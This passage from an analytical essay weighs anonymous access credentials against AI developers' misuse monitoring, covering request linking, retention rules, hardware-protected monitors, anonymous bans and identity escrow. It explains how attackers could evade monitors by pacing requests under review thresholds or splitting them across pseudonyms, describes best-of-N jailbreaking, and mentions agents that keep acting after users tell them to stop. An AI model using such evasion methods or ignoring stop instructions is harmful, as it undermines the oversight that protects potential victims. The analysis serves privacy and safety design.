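The two layers also affect each other, because an attack works better with more text from each person. In one of Patel and colleagues' comparisons with all 1,034 users, the first guess was correct for 39% of users with five known prompts per person and 62% with 20. If testers stop using their named accounts, the developer gets no new identified prompts from them and the old ones become dated. Pham and colleagues found that older samples can be less useful for matching, so the protection could improve over time.

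Anonymity helps the tester most with questions that many people might ask, such as how a common login system works. It helps much less with work on the hospital's network, because the host names reveal the client even if the developer never identifies the tester. A separate session for each client, and another for general questions, would at least keep one host name from exposing everything else the tester asks.

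## Can misuse be detected if requests cannot be linked?

The penetration tester can protect a client by keeping that client's work in a separate session, using tokens that nobody can link, but an attacker can hide a plan the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that the most serious misuse can often be seen only by looking at many requests together, which a fully unlinkable credential would make much harder. A pseudonym that lasts for a day or a month would let the developer link requests made during that period, but would give the user somewhat less privacy.

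### Attacks that take more than one request

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A defender could easily ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in. An honest penetration tester might also ask both.

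Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. It also mentions espionage and data extortion campaigns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and AI agents that keep acting after the user has told them to stop.

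Detecting these cases takes different amounts of linking. A developer can catch a runaway agent within a single session. Best-of-N prompts resemble each other so closely that software could probably group them by their text, without any pseudonym. To connect Houze's two questions, the developer would need to know that they came from the same person. If several people run an espionage campaign together, even a permanent pseudonym for each of them wouldn't connect one person's requests to another's.

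Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's gives the number of attacks that this kind of monitoring has caught and single-request checks missed. The argument is still plausible, because decomposition attacks are designed to make each request look harmless, and links between accounts exposed the distillation campaigns against Claude.

The third tier of Feldman and colleagues' scheme for biological AI tools is monitoring over time. A tool's host would look for users who repeatedly trigger warnings, use the tool in unexpected ways or do work that doesn't fit their stated research. Once enough warning signs accumulated, a person would review the case before the user lost access. Feldman and colleagues say that monitoring without verified identities can't show who was responsible. But the host can still detect the pattern without a name, as long as the user keeps the same label.

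### Forty weak clues

A simple calculation shows how much linking can matter. Suppose that there is one attacker for every 100,000 honest users, and that someone sends 40 requests, each of which is 1.3 times likelier to come from an attacker than from an honest user. One such request is almost worthless as evidence. If the developer can link all 40, it can multiply the ratios:

> combined ratio = 1.3⁴⁰ ≈ 36,000
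>
> odds that the user is an attacker ≈ 36,000 / 100,000 = 0.36
>
> probability = odds / (1 + odds) ≈ 27%

Now suppose the user sends the same requests over four days, ten a day, under a different pseudonym each day. The developer sees what look like four people, and each group of ten requests has a combined ratio of only 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. The probability that any one pseudonym belongs to an attacker is about 0.014%.

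Multiplying the ratios assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that among attackers, and separately among honest users, one request doesn't help to predict the next. Real requests often aren't independent. A tester who spends a week on a hospital's network will send many similar requests for the same innocent reason, and 40 of them might provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. The combined ratio would then be 14 even with perfect linking. Multiplication can also understate the evidence, since Houze's two questions might each have a ratio close to 1 and still be suspicious as a pair.

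Even at 27%, nearly three quarters of the users with such a record would be innocent, so the record justifies an investigation but not a ban. This supports Feldman and colleagues' insistence on human review.

If a developer could see only one day at a time, lowering its threshold to review every pseudonym with a ratio of about 14 would produce many false alarms. The ratio averages exactly 1 over honest users if the developer has calculated it correctly, so at most one honest user in 14 can reach 14. With 10,000 honest testers, that means up to about 700 false alarms a day. At a threshold of 36,000, applied once to each tester's full record, the expected number of false alarms is less than one.

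Linking matters much less when each request is strong evidence of misuse. If an attacker were ten times as likely as a legitimate user to send each request, five requests would be enough to make the odds even that the sender is an attacker, and a daily pseudonym would usually be enough to link them.

### From one request to a permanent pseudonym

The tester's wallet can create pseudonyms in the same way as it creates the nullifier for a weekly allowance. It puts the secret key in the tester's credential through a keyed function F, together with a label for the period:

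> pseudonym = F(secret, period)

If the period is "5 December 2026", the pseudonym stays the same all day and changes at midnight. Without the secret, nobody can tell that Saturday's pseudonym and Sunday's belong to the same person. As with nullifiers, the issuer must not know the secret. The wallet also proves that it followed the formula, so the tester can't invent a second pseudonym for the same day.

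The table applies four choices of period to the 40 requests, assuming two sessions a day with five requests in each.

| The pseudonym changes | Highest ratio the monitor sees | What the monitor gains | What the user risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With every request | 1.3 | Nothing beyond each prompt | Only the links that the text itself creates |
| With every session | 3.7 | Repeated attempts and runaway agents within a session | One revealing prompt exposes that session |
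| Every day | 14 | Attacks that finish within a day | One revealing prompt exposes the day's work, including work for other clients |
| Never | 36,000 | Slow attacks and sudden changes in behaviour | One revealing prompt exposes everything under that pseudonym |

Session pseudonyms are less useful to the developer than the table suggests, because an attacker can start a new session for each question. They also reduce the user's privacy very little, because the conversation history sent with each message already links the requests in a session. That history can also link one daily pseudonym to the next. If the tester continues a conversation past midnight, the first request of the new day will contain the previous day's messages.

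Longer periods also force a careful attacker to slow down. If the developer reviews a pseudonym after ten suspicious requests, an attacker who knows this will stop at nine under each pseudonym. The attacker would finish all 40 requests on the fifth day with daily pseudonyms, but not until the fifth week with weekly ones.

With a daily pseudonym, the tester could also use one temporary pass all day without losing more privacy, because the developer can already link that day's requests.

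The wallet could add the developer's name to the inputs of F, so that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't combine their records of a tester by comparing pseudonyms. But they also couldn't use pseudonyms to link the requests of an attacker who divided a project between them.

### Adding up suspicion without linking requests

Another approach is to use the anonymous credit tokens described earlier and deduct more credits for suspicious requests, as Cloudflare proposed. If each deduction were proportional to the logarithm of the request's ratio, the total would track the combined evidence, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A user would run out of credits after 40 requests with a ratio of 1.3, or five with a ratio of about 8, and the developer would never learn which requests came from the same user.

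The method has several weaknesses:

- It can't recognise Houze's pair of questions, because it scores each one separately.
- The size of the charge tells an attacker how suspicious each prompt looked.
- An honest tester whose work looks suspicious all week would also run out of credits. Reassuring requests could not restore the balance, because the developer can return only credits that the user has set aside for the current request.

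It could still be a useful addition to a short-lived pseudonym. The pseudonym would let the developer see combinations of requests within a day, and the credits would limit slower misuse.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has retained prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models for 30 days. This class includes the Fable models, which share an underlying model with the Mythos models but have more safeguards. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but organisations with zero data retention had to accept storage if they wanted the strongest models.

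By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for reasons such as an automated warning, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Accepting those risks makes it more believable that Anthropic considers monitoring over time important, though it doesn't show that 30 days is the right length. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but doesn't explain why it chose 30 days.

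### Letting the customer keep the prompts

OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August. Its systems for customers with zero data retention had checked each interaction separately, and the new Private Safety Processing would look for patterns across related ones. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted under keys that the customer controls.
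2. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. The customer investigates using its own records, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant prompts if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that the systems discard the data after analyzing it and keep only narrowly defined signals about abuse. OpenAI makes one exception to the rule against human review. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can check and report them.

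Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something about it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, Gogia said that Anthropic and OpenAI differ over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia thought the design was feasible but expected verification to be the hard part.

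Anthropic moved in the same direction in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. An organisation can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and sends its warnings directly to the customer. Anthropic hasn't said how long the window is. Help Net Security notes that customers will also need staff to handle the warnings.

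| Arrangement | Who stores the prompts | Who receives warnings | Who can read a flagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud company through which the customer uses Claude | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer in full, and OpenAI in outline | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer agrees |
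| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer | The customer's own reviewers |

The 30-day rule was still in force in early December, but Anthropic had begun telling some organisations that they could use Fable with zero data retention, as it had promised eligible customers until the new safeguards were ready. A Chinese news report from 26 November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), still described those safeguards as reaching customers in phases.

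OpenAI has published the technical white paper on Private Safety Processing that it had promised for September, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to it. OpenAI's API documentation cites an appendix to the paper and tells customers who want zero retention with the new processing to set up storage they control. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers if it notifies them in writing. It then keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes those logs from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

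### A known customer with hidden prompts

Under all three arrangements, the developer knows which organisation it is serving and limits who can read the prompts. An anonymous credential instead hides the user's identity and leaves the prompts readable. The companies' choice makes sense for a bank or a hospital, which usually doesn't mind being known as a customer but may have a legal duty to protect its clients' data. It doesn't help a researcher who fears that an interest in a particular virus will attract attention.

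A developer couldn't make these arrangements anonymous just by removing the customer's name. Warning the customer works well when someone has stolen a key or an employee is misusing the model, because the organisation wants to find out. But if the customer is an anonymous freelancer, the warning goes to the suspect, who also holds the evidence. The freelancer could delete old prompts or claim to have none, unless the developer kept some cryptographic record of what the history should contain.

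The tester's firm could instead keep its employees' prompts and investigate warnings, while the developer would know only that an approved firm was responsible. But if the developer's software has to read from the firm's cloud account, the account is likely to identify the firm, as an allowlist of IP addresses would.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises also concern their employees rather than their software. Even if employees cannot read a customer's prompts, the software has to process them, and the customer needs some assurance about what that software does.

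### Monitoring inside protected hardware

Sealed-off hardware called a trusted execution environment could provide some of that assurance. The processor signs a certificate, called an attestation, identifying the exact code running inside. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks the attestation against a published fingerprint of the code, then encrypts the prompt so that only that environment can decrypt it.

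Anthropic and OpenAI have both explored this technology. Anthropic and Pattern Labs wrote a paper on it that covers protecting both the model and the customer's data. OpenAI introduced Private Inference, which it offers alongside Private Safety Processing, on 29 September 2026. On 25 November it announced tests with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI has given no date for general availability.

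A developer could, in principle, combine protected hardware with an anonymous credential:

1. The tester's wallet checks the attestation and encrypts its messages to the protected environment.
2. Through an intermediary that hides the IP address, it sends the prompt, a proof that the tester meets the access policy, and a long-lived pseudonym.
3. A monitoring program inside the environment compares the prompt with earlier ones under the same pseudonym.
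4. The model answers, and the monitor saves the updated record under a key that only approved code can obtain.
5. The developer learns the category and severity of any warning, and otherwise only what it needs for billing.

The monitor could then link all 40 requests in the example, but the developer's staff would not see the prompts or the pseudonym. The monitor would have almost as much information as an ordinary account provides, while the developer would have much less.

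Parts of this already exist. *OpenPcc* (2026) examined six designs for private AI services and built its own on ordinary commercial hardware. It reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute encrypt prompts all the way to the protected machine, delete them afterwards and hide which user sent them. Apple hides the user through an outside relay, so an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the machine to link a prompt to an IP address.

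*OpenPcc* calls for a private inference service to delete all user data once each request is complete. A monitor that compares requests has to break this rule by keeping either the prompts or a summary of them. The designers would need to state what the monitor keeps and for how long, and enforce those limits in code that outsiders can check.

Speed seems to be a smaller problem. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, the *OpenPcc* prototype added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time for each request, not counting the overhead of the protected hardware. That model is small, and the test didn't include a monitor that rereads weeks of prompts. The purely cryptographic alternative, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, is still far slower. According to *OpenPcc*, one such system produces about 0.2 tokens a second.

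### What users would still have to trust

The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the chip is up to date. Meta runs some of WhatsApp's AI features on protected AMD and NVIDIA hardware, as its *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes. An audit by the security firm Trail of Bits found two relevant flaws, reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Researchers had shown how to extract encryption keys from machines with older AMD firmware, and WhatsApp could have accepted such a machine as secure. Meta fixed this by checking the firmware version in a certificate signed by AMD. The attestations also contained no timestamp or random number from the user's device, so the device could not tell whether they were new.

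The operator also has to switch the protection on. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts he sent to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which sells only inference run in protected hardware. Miller reports that Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area.

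Hardware that works correctly will still run buggy code. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November. NEAR AI had set no password on an administrative function of its model-serving software, and a second bug in its proxy let the attacker reach that function from outside. A company that reviewed NEAR AI's software had noted the missing password in August but overlooked the other flaws the attacker used.

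Public code helps only if somebody competent examines it. Miller describes a weakness in the encryption used by Venice, a service that resells private inference. Someone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this since March. Larger companies can pay for better audits, but a frontier developer's monitoring system would also be a more attractive target.

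ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises users to adopt this kind of hardware only when the expected security benefit exceeds the development cost, and to account for the remaining risks. It also wants providers to let users verify every component they have to trust.

Outsiders need to examine a misuse monitor, but the developer has good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because an attacker with a copy of the monitor could test prompts against it until one passed. The developer could keep the detection model private and publish only the surrounding code that limits what the monitor can report.

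Those limits would have to be strict. If each warning has one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, there are 32 possible warnings, enough to assign a different one to each letter of the alphabet. A dishonest monitor could then spell out the name of the tester's client with one warning per letter. The published code could prevent most of this by allowing, for example, only one warning per pseudonym each month.

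The developer would also have to update the monitor as attackers changed their methods, and each update could introduce a new way to leak data. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract for a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. Appeals are difficult because a reviewer who sees only "cyber, high severity" can't judge whether the warning was fair. The user would have to disclose some prompts to contest it, and an anonymous tester might reveal a client's name by doing so.

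An attacker who breaks the protected chip can read the prompts, but the cryptography still prevents them from linking the tokens. If the monitor has used permanent pseudonyms, however, the attacker can group all the stored prompts by user, and one host name may be enough to identify the tester who wrote a whole group.

A pseudonym that changed every month would limit the damage if the monitor deleted old records. A developer with Anthropic's 30-day rule would lose relatively little, because it already deletes most prompts after that time. Detection would suffer mainly when an attack continued across the change. If the 40 requests were split evenly between the two pseudonyms, the developer would see two groups with ratios of about 190 each instead of one with a ratio of 36,000. An attacker who knew the date of the change could plan around it.

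## Can an offender be banned or named without naming everyone?

Suppose a developer's monitor flags a request to the cyber model, and a reviewer concludes that the sender was trying to break into a water company. The request came with a valid anonymous proof, so the developer knows only that one of 10,000 approved testers sent it. The developer could refuse to serve that tester again, make the tester lose money, or find out the tester's name. Cryptographers have proposed ways to do each of these without identifying the other 9,999 testers, and the developer can ban the offender without learning the offender's name.

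### When the issuer knows whose credential to cancel

The simplest way to end someone's access is to let a short-lived credential expire without renewing it. Signing 10,000 new credentials a week is very little work for a server.

To act sooner, the issuer can publish an accumulator, a single short value that represents the whole set of revoked credentials. In one common design, each credential contains a prime number. If the issuer has revoked the credentials numbered 3 and 5, it publishes:

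> A = g¹⁵ (modulo N)

Here g is a public number, 15 is 3 × 5, and nobody knows the factors of N. A holder whose number is 7 can use the fact that 15 − 2 × 7 = 1. The wallet computes w = g⁻² and shows that:

> A · w⁷ = g¹⁵ · g⁻¹⁴ = g (modulo N)

A holder whose number is 5 can't do this, because adding or subtracting multiples of 15 and 5 always gives a multiple of 5, never 1. The wallet puts the calculation inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the developer sees neither 7 nor w.

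Both methods work for a dismissed employee or a stolen laptop. They fail for the water company request because nobody knows which identity to revoke, as *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out. The issuer would keep renewing the offender's credential every week.

### "None of these flagged sessions was mine"

Services that hide users' identities and have no way to ban them can have trouble with abuse. *Privacy-Preserving Accountability in Online Messaging* (Tyagi, 2023) describes attacks on a Signal feature that hides who sent a message. The attacks left recipients open to spam, and Signal couldn't block the spammers in the usual way because it didn't know who they were.

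An anonymous blocklist makes every user prove that they aren't the offender. Tsang, Au and colleagues, in *BLAC*, described the first such system that needs no trusted party able to unmask users. At each login, the wallet picks a random number s and combines it with the secret in the user's credential:

> tag = F(secret, s)

The developer stores s and the tag with the session. If it later decides the session was harmful, it adds the pair to a public list. From then on, every wallet has to prove in zero knowledge that its secret would have produced a different tag for each s on the list. The offender's wallet can't do this. It checks the list before it logs in and disconnects if it finds one of its tags there, so the developer learns only that some banned user tried to connect.

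The daily pseudonym described earlier has the same form, with the date in place of s. A developer could therefore put one day's pseudonym and its date on the list. The ban would continue after the pseudonym changed, and the developer still couldn't link the offender's activity on other days.

Tsang and colleagues' scheme also lets a developer remove entries after a week or a month, or refuse only people with a certain number of strikes. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags an honest tester on one working day in 1,000. Over 250 working days, a one-strike rule would ban about 22% of honest testers, and a three-strike rule about 0.2%. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but a tester whose ordinary work resembles an attack will be flagged much more often. The three-strike rule also lets a real attacker be caught twice before being banned.

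As with the list of approved employers, everyone has to receive the same blocklist. Otherwise, a failed login could reveal who sent a particular request.

### The cost of a longer list

In BLAC, the size of the proof and the work of checking it both grow in proportion to the length of the list. Rosenberg (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, puts the size at 144 bytes per entry, so a user would have to upload 549 MiB to log in if the list had 4 million entries. Intel's system for proving that a chip is genuine without identifying it has had a similar problem, because each proof takes longer as the list of revoked chips grows.

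*SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) reduces the computation by dividing the list into chunks. The wallet proves once that it isn't in a given chunk, which takes 2.84 seconds for a 256-entry chunk, and can reuse that proof indefinitely. At login it combines the chunk proofs into one short proof that they all concern the same hidden secret. The server's work grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a roughly fixed amount of work.

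Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowBlock*, put the flagged tags into an accumulator instead. They compared their design with earlier ones on a list of 1,024 entries:

| Scheme | User's time for a proof | After 18 more bans | After lifting 18 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAC | 1.05 s | 1.05 s | 1.05 s |
| SNARKBlock | 0.54 s | 1.10 s | 0.54 s |
| ALPACA | 6.15 s | 17.5 s | No delay for most users, 17.5 s for a user whose ban is lifted |
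| ShadowBlock | 0.30 s | 0.35 s | 0.35 s |

ALPACA's proving time is long, but it doesn't grow with the length of the blocklist. ALPACA never deletes an entry from the list, and records a lifted ban as an exception.

These differences matter much less to a developer with 10,000 vetted testers than to a social network that bans thousands of people a day. If the developer had to ban anywhere near 1,024 testers, its vetting would already have a serious problem. At Rosenberg's rate, a BLAC proof for 1,000 entries would be 144 kilobytes, which is acceptable once per session but not with each of 10,000 daily requests.

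A banned tester could also keep spending any weekly credits they had already drawn. To limit this, the developer would have to require a blocklist proof at the start of each session, or issue credits for shorter periods.

### Penalties that arrive later

Shih and colleagues avoid searching a long list by making users check only their own past sessions. The user's wallet keeps a private record, for example "no strikes, not banned", and works as follows:

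1. At the start of a session, the wallet gives the developer a random-looking ticket and proves that it has added the ticket to its record.
2. If the developer later finds that the session was harmful, it posts the ticket on a public board with a penalty, such as a strike or a ban.
3. Before a new session, the wallet proves that it has recently compared its open tickets with the board, has applied any penalties, and still qualifies for access.

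Each update reveals a nullifier for the old record, so a banned user can't go back to a clean copy.

In the version for a single trusted server, proving good standing took 337 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and checking one ticket against the board took 571 milliseconds. The server needed 2.8 milliseconds to verify either proof. If the tester's software issued a ticket for each of 10,000 daily requests, checking them would take about 95 minutes. With one ticket per session and ten sessions a day, the wallet would have 300 open tickets after a month, and checking them all would take about three minutes a day.

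Tickets have to expire, or the wallet's work would keep growing. For Wikipedia, Shih and colleagues suggest 24 hours, because editors make 90% of their reversals within five hours. An AI developer that looks for slow attacks over 30 days would need to keep tickets open for at least that long. If it also let users go a day between checks, a banned user could keep access for up to a day.

### Coming back with a new credential

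These bans all fail if the offender can enrol again and receive a new secret. Tsang and colleagues therefore trust the issuer to give each user at most one credential, although the issuer can't trace how anyone uses it.

The 2024 paper *Personhood credentials* makes this limit one of its two basic requirements. The other is that each service sees its own stable pseudonym for the user, which nobody can link to the user's pseudonyms elsewhere, even if services and issuers collude. A developer could ban an offender by refusing the pseudonym, without a blocklist proof. But the pseudonym would also link everything an honest tester asked that developer. A developer can get the same protection against re-enrolment with less linking by combining one credential per person with daily pseudonyms and an anonymous blocklist.

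As with the weekly allowance, the limit applies to each issuer separately, so a tester who belongs to five accepted professional bodies could return four times after a ban. *Personhood credentials* favours several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust, and aims to limit how many credentials each person holds rather than guarantee exactly one. The professional bodies could stop a banned tester from returning by putting the same secret in all of that tester's credentials or by comparing their membership lists.

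A banned tester could also regain access by claiming to have lost their security key, since honest testers who lose theirs need replacements. If the secret was stored only on the lost key, the new credential will contain a different secret and the ban will no longer apply. The issuer could limit replacements to one a year or impose a waiting period, but honest testers would also lose work while they waited.

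Shih and colleagues also describe making new accounts less useful, which doesn't depend on checking real identities. In their example, a user with little reputation may make one edit a day and an established user ten. Like any cap on use, this would barely affect someone who needed only three answers about a pathogen.

### Sharing bans between developers

A person banned by one developer can apply to another. Feldman and colleagues propose that the hosts of biological AI tools keep a shared registry of people and institutions that have lost access, much as banks exchange information about suspicious customers. They argue that without it, offenders would move to another host, and competition would discourage hosts from banning anyone.

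Their registry contains names, but an anonymous blocklist could serve much the same purpose. BLAC lets each service choose whether other services can use its blocklist entries, and SNARKBlock lets a site build its blocklist from other sites' lists. If OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted credentials containing the same secret, a tester banned by OpenAI would then also fail Anthropic's check, and neither company would learn the tester's name.

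If developers share bans, one developer's mistake could exclude an honest person everywhere. Anthropic, for example, couldn't ask OpenAI who the person is and judge for itself. Rosenberg notes that a tag can incorporate the policy that applied to the session. Developers could use this to share bans only for the most serious offences, and only after human review.

### A deposit that the developer can burn

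The second stake in Crapis and Buterin's payment scheme is meant to deter breaches of the usage policy. If a request breaks the rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon, the developer can have the smart contract destroy this policy stake. The developer can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to accuse honest users. The blockchain records each destroyed stake with the nullifier of the offending request and, optionally, some evidence, so outsiders can see how often the developer does this.

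Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the contract finds the right deposit, since the nullifier is meant to hide which deposit a request belongs to. One solution would be to make users prove, before they withdraw a stake, that none of the punished nullifiers is theirs. Withdrawals would also need a delay, or an attacker could withdraw the stake before the developer noticed the attack.

If the developer publishes a penetration tester's prompt as evidence for a burn, it may expose the tester's client. If it publishes only a hash of the prompt, nobody can judge whether the burn was fair.

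The proposal offers no evidence that a stake would deter serious attackers. A simple calculation suggests that it usually wouldn't. Someone who cares only about money will go ahead unless:

> chance of detection × stake > expected gain

If an extortionist expects to make $50,000 from a break-in and has a 50% chance of detection, the stake would have to exceed $100,000 to deter them. An honest freelancer would then have to find $100,000 and, with a 2% chance of a mistaken burn each year, would face an expected loss of $2,000 a year. A government weapons programme could afford to lose the stake many times over, and a terrorist who expects to die has little reason to care about losing it.

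A smaller stake could still discourage best-of-N jailbreaking, which takes many attempts. If each detected attempt cost $100 and the developer detected half of them, 200 attempts would cost $10,000. For the most dangerous requests, however, penalizing the user after the model has answered is a poor substitute for refusing.

### Three of five trustees

A ban doesn't help the police find someone who has already attacked a water company. For that, a developer could use identity escrow, which lets designated parties uncover a user's identity under agreed conditions.

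The idea comes from group signatures, which let any member of a group sign a message without showing which member it was. According to Chator and colleagues, a group manager can normally trace the signer, and some later schemes divide that power among several parties. With five trustees, the procedure might be:

1. The trustees create a public key and divide the matching private key into five shares, any three of which are enough to decrypt.
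2. At the start of each session, the tester's wallet encrypts the tester's name with the public key. It adds fresh randomness so that no two encryptions look alike.
3. The wallet proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted name is the one in the tester's credential.
4. The developer stores the encrypted name, which it can't read.
5. If three trustees agree to identify the tester, each uses their own share to do part of the decryption, and the combined result is the name.

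Dividing the key into shares works because three points determine a parabola, just as two determine a line. Suppose the private key is 7, and the trustees receive the values of 7 + 2x + x² at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of them could reconstruct the curve and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. Two trustees would learn nothing about the key, because a parabola through their points could cross the axis anywhere. In step 5 the trustees never pool their shares, so opening one name doesn't give anyone the key to the rest.

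**Who decides?** The trustees might be a professional body, a university, a civil liberties group, a retired judge and a security agency. If the developer appointed and paid all five, the user would gain little over trusting the developer alone.

Before decrypting a name, the trustees would have to read the prompt as evidence, and it may contain a client's secrets. They would also need to know that the developer hasn't attached an innocent tester's encrypted name to somebody else's prompt. A group signature prevents such a swap because the wallet signs the message and the encrypted identity together. The name would still be only a lead, since a thief may have used the credential or the tester may have relayed a stranger's question.

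The trustees can usually take days, because the developer can refuse further requests within seconds. But they might be hard to reach in an emergency. If each trustee independently has a 20% chance of being unavailable on a given night, the chance that fewer than three can respond is about 6%.

A majority of the trustees could also be corrupt. If each trustee has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are is about 0.9%. Three corrupt trustees with access to the developer's logs could identify every user in them, possibly without anyone else finding out. To limit the damage, the trustees could create a new key each month and destroy the old shares, but users couldn't check that they had done so.

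Both calculations assume that the trustees act independently, but a court order can change that. If three trustees are in the same country, a court there may be able to compel all of them, and may forbid them to tell anyone. The user's protection would then depend on that country's law rather than on five separate judgements. Spreading the trustees over five countries would make them harder to compel, but would also slow justified requests.

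### Should anyone be able to name users?

Tsang and colleagues reject escrow for ordinary moderation. They argue that users can never be sure a trusted party will protect their privacy. They also argue that it places an undue burden on the system to define when that party may unmask someone and to make sure it judges fairly. Finally, they consider unmasking too harsh a punishment for much misbehaviour, for which a ban would be enough.

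Once a way of identifying users exists, other people will want to use it. Trustees who agreed to decrypt names only for planned mass killings may later be asked to do so in cases of fraud, leaks to journalists or insults to a head of state. Each new use requires only a change of rules, because the encrypted names are already in the logs.

A developer or a government might also add such a power secretly. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, in *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic*, showed that a dishonest device or app can hide identifying information inside normal Privacy Pass tokens, and that an auditor couldn't detect it even with all the protocol's private keys. They suggest that the same technique could be used for lawful identification, with the decryption key divided among independent parties, and that it would work with existing servers. This makes escrow easier to introduce, but users who can't inspect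 their own software can't rule it out. An independent program that replaces the device's random values can block some of these hidden channels, but not all.

Supporters of escrow can reply that named KYC already gives this power to one company. OpenAI and Anthropic can look up who sent a request without asking anyone, and so can an employee with the right access or a government with a valid order. Requiring three of five outsiders to cooperate protects users' privacy better than that, but less well than a credential that nobody can trace.

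The right comparison for escrow is whatever the developer would otherwise do. For the most dangerous tier, that is probably a named account. For lower tiers, the developer may not need names at all. Even Feldman and colleagues, who want every request to be traceable, propose loss of access as the main penalty, and an anonymous blocklist can impose it.

### Appeals by people who did nothing wrong

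Feldman and colleagues let each host decide how appeals work and how long reviews may take. Appealing is harder for an anonymous user than for a named one. The user's wallet can prove that a flagged session was theirs without revealing their name, because BLAC lets users claim a tag as well as deny one. The user could then explain the request through an anonymous mailbox.

An explanation alone may not persuade the developer to lift a ban. If the monitor flagged a scan of a hospital's network, the best evidence that the scan was legitimate is the contract with the hospital, but the contract names the tester's firm. Instead of showing it to the developer, the tester could show it to the professional body that issued the credential, which already knows the tester's name. That body could sign a statement that the hospital had authorised the work in the flagged session. The developer could then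 lift the ban without learning who the tester was, but the professional body would learn what the tester had asked the model. If the developer issued the credential itself, the tester would need another intermediary or would have to give up their anonymity to appeal.

A developer can reverse a mistaken ban by removing an entry from the list, but it can't recover a burned stake or make trustees forget a name. A burn should therefore wait until the appeal period ends. Trustees could also give the user a week's notice, posted under the user's pseudonym, before they open the name. That would give an innocent tester time to find the contract, but it would also give a guilty user time to destroy evidence or leave the country. In urgent cases the trustees would probably have to open the name first and hear the appeal afterwards.

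## Would the law let a developer not know its user?

As the law stood in early December 2026, a developer was mostly free not to know its users. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general rule that makes AI developers learn the name of each person who uses their models, so OpenAI and Anthropic check identities largely by choice. Sanctions law comes closest to such a rule. It forbids developers to serve certain people and can punish them for doing so by accident, which gives them a strong reason to collect names even though nobody has ordered them to.

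### Rules about computing power

The best-known proposal to bring KYC into AI targeted companies that rent out chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could use them over the internet. They wanted providers to identify customers above a certain threshold of computing operations and report high-risk ones to the government. Providers could calculate the operations from the chip-hours they billed, without looking at what the customer was doing. The proposal covered training new models but not the large-scale use of finished ones.

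A 2021 executive order had already told the US Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud providers' foreign customers, and in January 2024 the department published a draft rule that also dealt with the training of large AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the draft as not enacted in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Even a final rule might not have affected the penetration tester, because the draft covered services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas the tester sends prompts to a model that the developer chose and runs.

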